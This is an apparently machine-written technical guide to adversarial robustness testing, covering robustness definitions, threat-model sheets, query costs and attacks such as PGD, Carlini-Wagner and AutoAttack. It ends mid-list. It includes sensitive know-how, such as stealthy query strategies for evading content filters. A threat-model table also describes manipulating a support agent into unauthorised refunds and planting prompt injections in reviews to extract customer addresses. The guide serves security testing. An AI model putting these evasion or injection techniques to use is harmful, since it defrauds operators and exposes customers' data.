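# Testing the Adversarial Robustness of Deployed AI: Choosing Attacks, Adapting Them and Reporting the Results

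## What an adversarial robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep producing correct outputs when someone deliberately looks for inputs that make it fail. An ordinary accuracy test counts the system's errors on inputs that nobody picked to make it fail. In an adversarial robustness test, the tester acts as the attacker and alters those inputs, or writes new ones, to cause an error. An input built to make a model produce a wrong or forbidden output is usually called an adversarial example.

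The best-known adversarial examples are images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) shows a neural network that labels a picture of a handwritten eight correctly, but labels almost the same picture, with no pixel changed by more than a small fixed amount, as a two. An early case in text is spam, where a sender rewords a message until the filter lets it through. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) automated this kind of rewording with TextFooler, a program that generates adversarial texts against language classifiers without access to their internals. Tabular records, which are rows of named fields such as a loan application, have adversarial examples too. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) gives the example of an applicant who changes a minor field, the number of pets, until the model accepts the application,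 while leaving important fields such as income and age nearly unchanged.

All these attacks happen at run time, when the model is finished and the attacker controls only what goes into it. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns a fault, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until an input contains a particular trigger. Testing for poisoning needs other methods, which have to examine where the training data came from and what the model learned from it. The subject here is attacks at run time.

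### Two definitions of robustness

A claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do. Without one, the claim is false, because an attacker could replace a picture of an eight with a picture of a two. This limit is part of the threat model, the claim's assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change allowed to an input. A common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

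Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, set out the two definitions in common use. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the system's ordinary data $\mathcal{X}$, $y$ is the right answer for it, and $f$ is the model. $D$ measures the distance between $x$ and an altered version $x'$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For each input, the formula takes the highest loss over all altered versions within the budget, then averages these losses over inputs. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With that loss, the formula gives the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change causes an error. The remaining share is the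 true robust accuracy.

The other definition fixes the error and looks for the distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} D(x,x')\right]$$

One measure of adversarial robustness is the average size of the smallest change to an input that causes an error. A larger value means a more robust model. The set $A_{x,y}$ contains the inputs that count as adversarial examples for $x$. If any error counts, this is every input the model gets wrong. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, it is only the inputs that produce that answer.

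The two measures are related but can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose that on three test inputs the smallest harmful changes are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 for model P, and 0.08 each time for model Q. P has the better average distance, 0.09 against 0.08. At a budget of 0.06, though, P withstands every permitted change on only one of the three inputs, while Q does so on all three. The fixed-budget measure is more useful when the tester knows how large a change the real attacker can make. The average distance is more useful when nobody can name a budget in advance.

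Either way, the result can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation*, a network trained in the usual way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, got 0.65% of the test digits wrong. An attack that could change each pixel's value by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 27.72%. When the limit was 0.2, the error rate reached 99.57%.

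Both formulas fit images best, because an image of an eight still shows an eight after a small change in brightness. For tabular data, the choice of $D$ is disputed. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that changes should be limited by their cost to the attacker, since a fraudster doesn't need the altered record to resemble the original. It also objects to counting all successes equally, because one fraudulent record may bring in far more money than another.

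The definitions fit language models even less well. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that developers want a chatbot never to produce harmful instructions, whatever the user types, so there is no original input to stay close to. Researchers almost always let the attacker write any text. The maximum then runs over every possible prompt, the smallest distance has no obvious meaning, and the loss depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as harmful. Only the idea of a worst case carries over from the formula, and that case is still difficult to find.

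### Why the result is an upper bound

Random sampling can estimate a system's average accuracy, but it can easily miss the worst case. Accuracy measured on a few hundred or a thousand ordinary inputs will be close to the true accuracy. But Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may go straight to the failure.

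A robustness test can't try every permitted change. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even if each pixel could only go up by the full budget, go down by it or stay the same, a single image would have $3^{784}$ versions, a number with 375 digits. More generally, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the computation needed for a naive exhaustive search may grow exponentially with the dimension of the input.

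Testers therefore use a search that takes short cuts. The most common one for images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes, for every pixel, which direction of change would raise the loss, moves all the pixels a small step that way, pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats. After some number of steps it stops at an altered image, $a(x)$. Since $a(x)$ is just one of the permitted versions of $x$, the loss there cannot exceed the maximum:

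$$L\big(f(a(x)),y\big)\;\le\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

This is true of every input and every attack, and it remains true after averaging over inputs. The measured loss can therefore fall short of the true worst-case loss but never exceed it, which makes measured robust accuracy an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Errors in the distance measure also overstate robustness, because an attack that misses the nearest adversarial example will return one farther away.

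Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall in the measured loss the model's "obscurity" to the attack. A model has high obscurity if it has many adversarial examples that this attack fails to find. Adding test inputs does not reduce obscurity; it only gives a more precise estimate of the loss under that attack. The bound is also subject to sampling error, which can go in either direction and matters most when the test set is small. It also requires that every success the tester counts is real, which is easy to check for an image of a digit and much harder for a language model's free text.

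A successful attack therefore proves more than a failed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The handwritten eight shows how little a failed attack proves. PGD, with 200 steps and 10 starting points, did not change the model's classification of the image, but an exact solver then found a change within the same budget that made the model classify it as a two.

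For small networks, an exact solver can determine whether any permitted change causes an error by expressing the problem as a system of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this for an MNIST classifier with a budget of 0.1 per pixel. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and a certificate, meaning a proof that none exists, for all the others. The true robust accuracy for that network and those digits is therefore exactly 95.62%, rather than at most 95.62%.

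When the exact worst-case error rate can't be computed, an attack can still bound it from below and a proof, or certificate, can bound it from above. For one MNIST network in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation*, trained to make such proofs easy, PGD caused errors on 2.11% of digits and the proof allowed for at most 2.23%, which leaves 12 digits in 10,000 undecided. The same kind of training worked poorly on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 classes. The bounds were still close, at 90.88% under PGD and 93.87% from the proof, but a network with such a high error rate is of little use. A network trained by a rival method had a lower error rate under PGD, 70.03%, but no proof to bound it from above. For language models, Rando and colleagues hold that no existing defence yields a system whose security anyone can formally quantify.

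For nearly every deployed system, then, only the upper bound is available, and its usefulness depends on the attacks used to obtain it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) applies the same concern to attack software. It presents AttackBench, which compares implementations of attacks by how well they reveal a model's true worst case. The paper's reason for doing this is that a guarantee derived from a flawed test may be invalid.

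### What the attacker knows

How thoroughly an attack can search for adversarial examples depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, as PGD requires. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a full set of probabilities or just a label. The threat model may also set a query budget, which caps the number of submissions. A black-box attacker can also prepare adversarial examples on a different model and then submit them to the target. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) reports a trial of this method on a fraud-detection model in production. The model gave 35 altered transactions, 80% of those submitted, lower risk scores than their originals. This shows that the attack affected a working system, but not that the transactions would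 have gone through.

A test limited to black-box access, which is what customers of a commercial product normally have, relies on the system's details staying secret. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a foundation of cryptography dating from 1883, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, the equivalent of an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

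A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so true robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold. This does not mean that every white-box algorithm is stronger than every black-box one. Some models have adversarial examples but gradients that are useless for finding them, a property called gradient masking. On such a model, a method that ignores gradients can beat one that follows them, and a white-box tester can use both.

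Knowledge of the design matters because it lets the attacker adapt. A static test set is a collection of attack inputs chosen before the defence existed and not changed in response to it. An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs or tunes using knowledge of the defence. The inequality above covers both, so a static set gives a valid upper bound, but that bound can be very loose. For example, a filter that recognises every prompt in a published collection will score perfectly on it but may miss the first reworded prompt. Adaptation is a matter of degree. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, although almost all of these had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive.

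### Counting by input

Because the definition takes the maximum for each input before averaging, a tester who runs several attacks has to combine their results input by input. Take 100 inputs that the system classifies correctly. Attack A succeeds on inputs 1 to 40, and attack B succeeds on inputs 31 to 70. Both attacks fail on only 30 inputs, so the robust accuracy to report is 30%. A report that quotes the best single attack will give 60%, because each attack on its own fails on 60 inputs.

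In symbols, let $c(a(x))$ be 1 if the system still classifies input $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. With $n$ inputs,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} c(a(x))\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(a(x))$$

The left side is the per-input worst case, 30% in the example, and the right side is the best single attack, 60%. The two attacks' success rates alone don't determine the left side. Two attacks that each break 40 inputs may break the same 40, which leaves 60%, or entirely different ones, which leaves 20%, so the tester has to record which inputs each attack broke. If the threat model sets a query budget, the two attacks combined must stay within it.

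Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built this way of counting into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks on image classifiers. One defended model they tested labelled 79.28% of its test images correctly with no attack. Under each attack alone, its accuracy was 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. The first figure came from a white-box attack that broke nothing, and the last came from the only one of the four attacks that uses no gradients. Only 18.50% of the images were labelled correctly under every one of the four attacks, compared with the 52.4% claimed in the defence's own paper.

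Pooling lowered the figure by only two points there. In Croce and Hein's main results for defences without a random component, pooling never lowers the figure by much more than that, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the per-input figure. A tester should therefore expect a smaller gap than the 30 points in the worked example. Results can differ much more between one attack and another. A tester who had tried only the attack that broke nothing would have reported 79.28% for this model.

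## Defining the attacker and the system under test

Before choosing attacks, a tester has to decide who the attacker is and what counts as the system. For a deployed system, the threat model should state the attacker's goal and knowledge, which changes they can make to an input, how many inputs they can submit, and how much money and time they will spend. These limits also apply to the tester. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack that exceeds them may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute a claim that the system is robust within them.

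An attacker's broadest goal is to cause any error, but most attackers want a particular one. Someone who writes a malicious program wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector blocks a harmless program. When a system can act as well as classify, the attacker may want it to take a forbidden action, such as making a payment.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to describe what an attacker knows. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found the terms used inconsistently. For example, a white-box attacker has the training data in one paper but not in another. They recommend stating, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether the attacker can read the component or alter it.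 The threat model should also specify what output the attacker sees, since a predicted label alone reveals much less than a full set of scores.

### Where the system ends

A deployed model usually has other defences around it. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe four layers that a spammer on Facebook had to get past. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots, and so blocks attacks that submit many queries in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. The fourth consists of content classifiers, such as nudity detectors, which are the usual target in research papers. A separate stage decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked the post, and may get different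 responses to the same image.

A test of the product has to include pre-processing, filters, the model, any tools the model can use, rate limits, account bans and human review. A test of the model alone shows how much protection would remain if the other layers failed, which is useful when choosing between models, but it doesn't show how often a spammer gets an image posted.

The bare model can look weaker than the product, because an attack that needs thousands of rapid queries may never get past the automation layer. It can also look stronger, because feeding inputs straight to the model and counting wrong labels misses some successful attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on image-resizing code, in which the picture shows something different after resizing. The classifier labels the resized picture correctly, but the attacker still succeeds. In another case, researchers showed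 flat "phantom" human figures to real self-driving cars, and the cars stopped, as their makers intended them to do for a person.

Testing each layer separately and multiplying the success rates works only if the layers are independent. If 40% of altered images pass the classifier and 10% of the spammer's accounts survive the account checks, the combined success rate would then be 4%. The layers were not independent at Facebook, where a suspicious account could get a lower rate limit even when the system didn't block it.

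### Three threat-model sheets

The table below shows a threat-model sheet filled in for three invented systems, with invented numbers. A real operator would take the numbers from its own rules and records.

| | Image moderation filter | Customer-support agent | Loan-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A photo-sharing site blocks pornography | A shop's language model answers customers and can issue refunds | A bank's model scores applications for a $10,000 loan |
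| Attacker | A spammer advertising a pornographic site | A customer with no right to a refund | An applicant whom the bank would refuse |
| Goal | The advert stays up for 24 hours | The shop pays a refund that its rules forbid | The bank approves the loan |
| Knowledge | Knows that a filter exists; has no code or parameters, but can run public image models | Knows the published refund rules; hasn't seen the agent's instructions | Knows general advice on credit scores; doesn't know the model or its cut-off |
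| Permitted changes | Any edit that leaves the advert recognisable | Any text in the chat | Any field the applicant fills in or can really alter, as long as the record stays possible |
| Feedback | Posted or blocked, with no score | The agent's replies, and the payment if it arrives | Approved or refused |
| Query budget | 2,000 uploads, at most 70 of them flagged | 20 conversations of 30 messages | 3 applications |
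| Money and time | $200 for ten accounts; one week | $50 in purchases; two days | $500; six months |
| Inside the boundary | Resizing, classifier, account rules, human review | Instructions, model, refund tool, payment limits, staff approval | Identity checks, credit records, model, cut-off, loan officer |

The image sheet doesn't require the change to each pixel to be small, because a spammer can alter the picture visibly as long as it still works as an advert.

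For the support agent, successes are much easier to count if the attacker's goal is a payment rather than harmful text, because the shop's payment records show whether a refund went out. If the agent promises a refund and the payment software refuses it, this attacker has failed, though the shop may still want to know about the promise. Prompt injection needs a separate sheet because the attacker is different. Someone who plants instructions in a product review that the agent will read may never see the agent's replies, and may want customers' addresses instead of money.

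Almeida, writing on the engineering site of the bank Nubank, notes that some people want loans they aren't sure they can repay, which gives them a financial reason to manipulate the model. An applicant limited to three applications can't find a weakness by trial and error and has to prepare the attack elsewhere. A fraud ring with a hundred identities could make 300 applications, and its successes would cost the bank more. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) explain in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that after an ordinary mistake the borrower may repay voluntarily or a court may force repayment, while a fraudster may already have moved the money out of reach. They think the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. The ring therefore needs its own sheet.

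### What a detected query costs

The image sheet has two query limits because a blocked upload costs the spammer far more than one that goes through. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

Here $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries and $c_0$ is the basic cost of each one. $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter classifies as bad, rightly or wrongly, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of each flagged query, such as the risk of losing an account.

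Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often existing attacks would trigger such a filter. They used an ordinary ImageNet classifier and treated the class the attacker wanted to escape as the flagged class. In all six set-ups, at least half of the queries were flagged, and in one, 84% were.

An attacker who sees only the filter's decision often starts with two images, one that passes and one that gets blocked, and looks for the point between them where the decision changes. Suppose there are 1,000 steps from one image to the other. Repeated halving finds the point in about 10 queries, of which about half get blocked. Moving one step at a time from the passing image may take up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one gets blocked. A compromise is to take large steps until the first block and then small steps within the last interval, which takes at most about 63 queries, two of them blocked.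 An attack repeats this search many times, so the reduction in blocked queries adds up.

Debenedetti and colleagues made a stealthy version of an existing attack, RayS, by adding the step-by-step search, and tested both versions on 200 images against a commercial filter for sexual content. To get the median change down to 32/255 per pixel, which was noticeable but left the content intact, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The stealthy version needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged. The original is therefore better if all queries count equally. If each query counts as 1 unit and a flagged query adds a penalty of 1,000, the original totals 172,225 units and the stealthy version 79,311. Meta's rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so the attacker would need about 25 accounts for the original and 12 for the stealthy version.

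These numbers of accounts are calculated, not observed. The commercial service charged the same for every query and expected to receive sexual images, so the test didn't show whether a social network would have noticed the attack earlier. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries are not free either, and that earlier stealthy attacks made millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues accept part of this objection. When they limited the total change across an image instead of the change to each pixel, their stealthy attacks needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries as the originals, which they consider probably impractical.

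Since nobody outside the company knows the real costs, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can put in other prices. Neither count measures human work. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, until seven detectors classed them as legitimate. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two people with extensive expertise, used 320 queries and finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see what their rivals did. The third-place team, a single person, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team's 9,982 queries were probably automated and required little human effort. A ranking by queries is therefore a poor guide to which attack would take a criminal the least money or time, so the sheet lists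 money and time separately.

### The dispute over realism

Researchers disagree about how much the attacker in a test should know. Carlini and colleagues want the tester to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle, and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of it. Secret details can leak, and a result that depends on their secrecy then no longer holds. Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual limit on pixel changes does not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, so the test is still informative when the model fails it.

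Apruzzese and colleagues think tests should be based on what attacks cost. They argue that real attackers use the cheapest method that works, and that a company with a limited budget should deal with common threats first. Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks on these pages were simple, with no sign that anyone had computed a gradient. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping.

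This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. An attack that made the detector confident a page was safe would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't prove how any given page was made. The sample does show that simple tricks can make a commercial detector uncertain, so a test that leaves them out is incomplete.

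Later work supports the view that outsiders face real obstacles. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks do worse against real cloud services than claimed in research papers, some of which give success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders have no access to gradients and that the systems aren't built to answer their queries.

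An attacker without gradients can still search for a successful attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would try random changes and keep the best one, but otherwise search much as the paper's gradient-based attack does. If so, gradients mainly save time, and the fact that they have not been seen in real incidents is little reassurance against an attacker who has enough time.

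Raff and colleagues turn the cost argument into a formula for deciding whether a robust model is worth having. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, and that the robust model is wrong no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and the extra training is free, the robust model is worthwhile only when $z < Ap$. For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, that threshold falls to about 86.3%.

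So the decision depends heavily on $p$ and on how much harm a successful attack does, and robustness tests measure neither. Raff and colleagues suggest carefully rechecking a random sample of the system's past predictions to put an upper bound on $p$. If attacks made up 1% of inputs, a sample of 300 would contain no attacks only about 5% of the time. This works only if the people checking can recognise an attack, and $p$ could be higher next year.

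### How much access an auditor needs

A successful attack with full knowledge of the system proves that harmful inputs exist, but not that an outsider would find them within the expected attacker's budget. If a thorough search with full knowledge finds nothing, that is evidence that weaker attackers who can make the same changes would fail too. If an attack succeeds within the expected attacker's budget, somebody could exploit the problem now. If it fails, the operator learns only that one kind of attacker, with particular methods and a particular budget, did not get through. That result may no longer hold after a leak, a drop in account prices or the release of a better public tool.

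Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research may assume perfect knowledge, so the dispute is mostly about what a company should pay for first. For an audit, there is usually a stronger case for giving the auditor more access than the expected attacker has. An auditor may have two weeks, while attackers have years and can share what they learn. Access to the model makes up for some of that difference. The case is strongest when a single successful attack would do severe harm or when attackers may obtain the model themselves. Raff and colleagues doubt that most companies need robust models, but they make an exception for models that may have been stolen and models that ship to users. Their example is Cylance, an antivirus product with a list of trusted files. Anyone with a copy of the product could work out which files were on the list and add pieces of them to a malicious file, which the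 product then accepted.

An auditor with full access still needs to test the product. They can use that access to find attacks that work, then retry them through an ordinary account under the limits on the sheet. If an attack works only on the bare model, the model has a weakness, but the other layers currently block the attack. Weaknesses that can also be exploited through the ordinary account need fixing first.

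Outside auditors often can't get this far. Only 20% of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real systems. Attacking a live product without permission may break its terms of use or the law, and the operator's permission may not be enough if another company supplies the model. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish outline diagrams of their systems, and they recommend bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, with clear rules for researchers. The price of queries also limits testing. Debenedetti and colleagues note that, for this reason, earlier tests of this kind against commercial services used only three to five images, which is far too few to estimate a success rate.

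The auditor and operator also need to agree on bans and logs. The auditor needs ordinary accounts to test whether the operator bans attackers, and exempt accounts to test the defenses that an early ban would keep the auditor from reaching. The operator's logs should show which layer stopped each attempt, because otherwise the auditor may credit the model with a block that came from a rate limit.

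Finally, the system may change during the test. Rando and colleagues warn that companies update closed language models without announcing it, sometimes in response to newly published attacks. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Thursday, the company may have patched the model, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. Ideally, the operator freezes one version until the audit ends. If the operator refuses, the auditor can submit the same set of inputs several times every day, so that a lasting change in the responses reveals an update. Steady responses don't prove that nothing changed, since a patch may affect only the attacks it was written to stop.

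## Choosing attacks for image inputs

Images are well suited to the search for adversarial examples because a computer stores an image as numbers, which an attack can raise or lower slightly. The tester must first decide how to measure the size of a change and how large a change to allow.

### Norms and budgets

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Attacks usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to them, there are three common ways, called norms, to measure its size:

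$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_0=\text{number of }i\text{ with }\delta_i\neq 0$$

An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits how much any single value can change, so the attacker can change the whole image slightly. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can make a large change in one place by making smaller ones elsewhere. An $\ell_0$ budget limits how many values can change, but not how much each one changes.

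A linear classifier with three inputs shows the difference. It multiplies the inputs by the weights (0.5, −1, 0.8), adds a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the total is 0.2, which is the margin. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The total falls by 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.23, and the label flips. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, the attacker does best by changing the inputs in proportion to their weights, by about (−0.036, 0.073, −0.058). The total then falls by only about 0.14, so the label stays the same. With an $\ell_0$ budget of one input, the attacker can flip the label by raising the second input by slightly more than 0.2.

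An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the total by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which grows with the number of inputs. If a classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, changing each input by 8/255 can lower the total by 0.96, which may be enough to change the label, even though each input contributes only 0.0003.

A budget means little without its norm. For a 32-by-32 color photograph, changing every value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, over three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids. Robustness in one norm may not carry over to another. *Mind the box* (2021) used the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes, with a budget that averages about one brightness step per value. One classifier trained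 to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks was 88.7% accurate on ordinary images and 4.9% accurate under this attack. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that testing leading models in several norms revealed a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

Carlini and colleagues explain that small-change tests assume the change leaves the image's true class the same, so the budget has to be small enough for that to hold. The tester can check this by showing people images altered at several budgets and finding where they start to disagree with the original label. The threat model may require a smaller budget, for example if somebody inspects the image and would notice visible noise. Otherwise testers tend to use customary budgets, such as 8/255, which make results comparable with published ones but don't describe any particular attacker.

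*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images that the standard attacks produce with it. This objection matters only if the deployed system has such a detector. If it does, the detector belongs inside the system boundary, and the attacker may look for images that fool both the detector and the classifier. Reporting accuracy at several budgets lets readers who disagree about the right budget find the result for the one they prefer.

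### From one step to projected gradient descent

The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step to the edge of the $\ell_\infty$ budget:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

For the linear classifier above, this change lowers the total by 0.23, the most any change within the budget can, because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so the direction that raises the loss at the original image may be a poor one further away. The loss might rise until the change reaches 3/255 and then fall before it reaches 8/255, but FGSM would test only the image at 8/255.

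A test with FGSM alone can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy was 86.36% on unaltered images, 60.44% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, 52.70% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, and 48.10% under AutoAttack. FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points.

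Projected gradient descent (PGD), outlined earlier, repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the update is

$$x_{i+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range back to the nearest permitted value.

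With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 reaches 108 after four steps if the gradient keeps pointing upwards, and the projection then holds it there. A value of 250 can only rise to 255. For an $\ell_2$ budget, PGD divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if its length exceeds the budget.

The tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the loss. Together, the steps need to be able to cross the permitted range. With $\alpha=\epsilon/10$, 20 steps can take a value from one end of its range to the other, but five steps can't reach the edge from the original image. Random starting points help because a search from one start may get stuck. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) instead chose the starting direction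 to suit the model. This lowered accuracy under a simple iterated attack by about one point or less on three of the four defences compared, and from 55.00% to 38.24% on the fourth.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives the right class. The model computes its probabilities from raw class scores, called logits. Suppose the four highest logits are 6, 4, 1 and 0, and a defence multiplies all the logits by 100. The predicted labels don't change, so the model has the same adversarial examples as before. But $p_y$ is now so close to 1 that the gradient is zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and PGD with this loss stays where it started.

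### Attacks that look for the smallest change

PGD needs a budget in advance. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, which is the other definition of robustness given at the start. The best-known example is the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. In its $\ell_2$ form, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq y}z_j(x+\delta),\;0\Big)$$

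where $z_y$ is the logit of the right class and the $z_j$ are those of the wrong ones. The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while the right class still has the highest logit, and drops to zero once a wrong class catches up.

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the attack weights causing a misclassification relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too low, the attack barely alters the image and fails, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large change. The attack tries a value, raises it after a failure, lowers it after a success, and keeps the smallest successful change. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w+1)$ and searches over $w$, which can take any value.

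For the linear classifier above, the smallest $\ell_2$ change that removes the margin is 0.2 divided by the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, 1.375, or about 0.145. For a neural network, the attack returns only the smallest change it found. One run gives a distance for each image, and the share of images with a distance above $\epsilon$ estimates robust accuracy at any $\epsilon$. However, each image needs several searches with different values of $c$.

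The name "C&W" can mislead in tables of results. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports "C&W" results at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 with 30 steps. A report should therefore state the norm, the loss and whether the attack had a fixed budget.

### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack removes most of these choices by using a fixed set of four attacks. The attacks run in order, and each one receives only the images that withstood the previous attacks. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack without adapting it to individual defences. In all but one of 49 cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

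**APGD-CE** is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, which halves when the loss stops rising.

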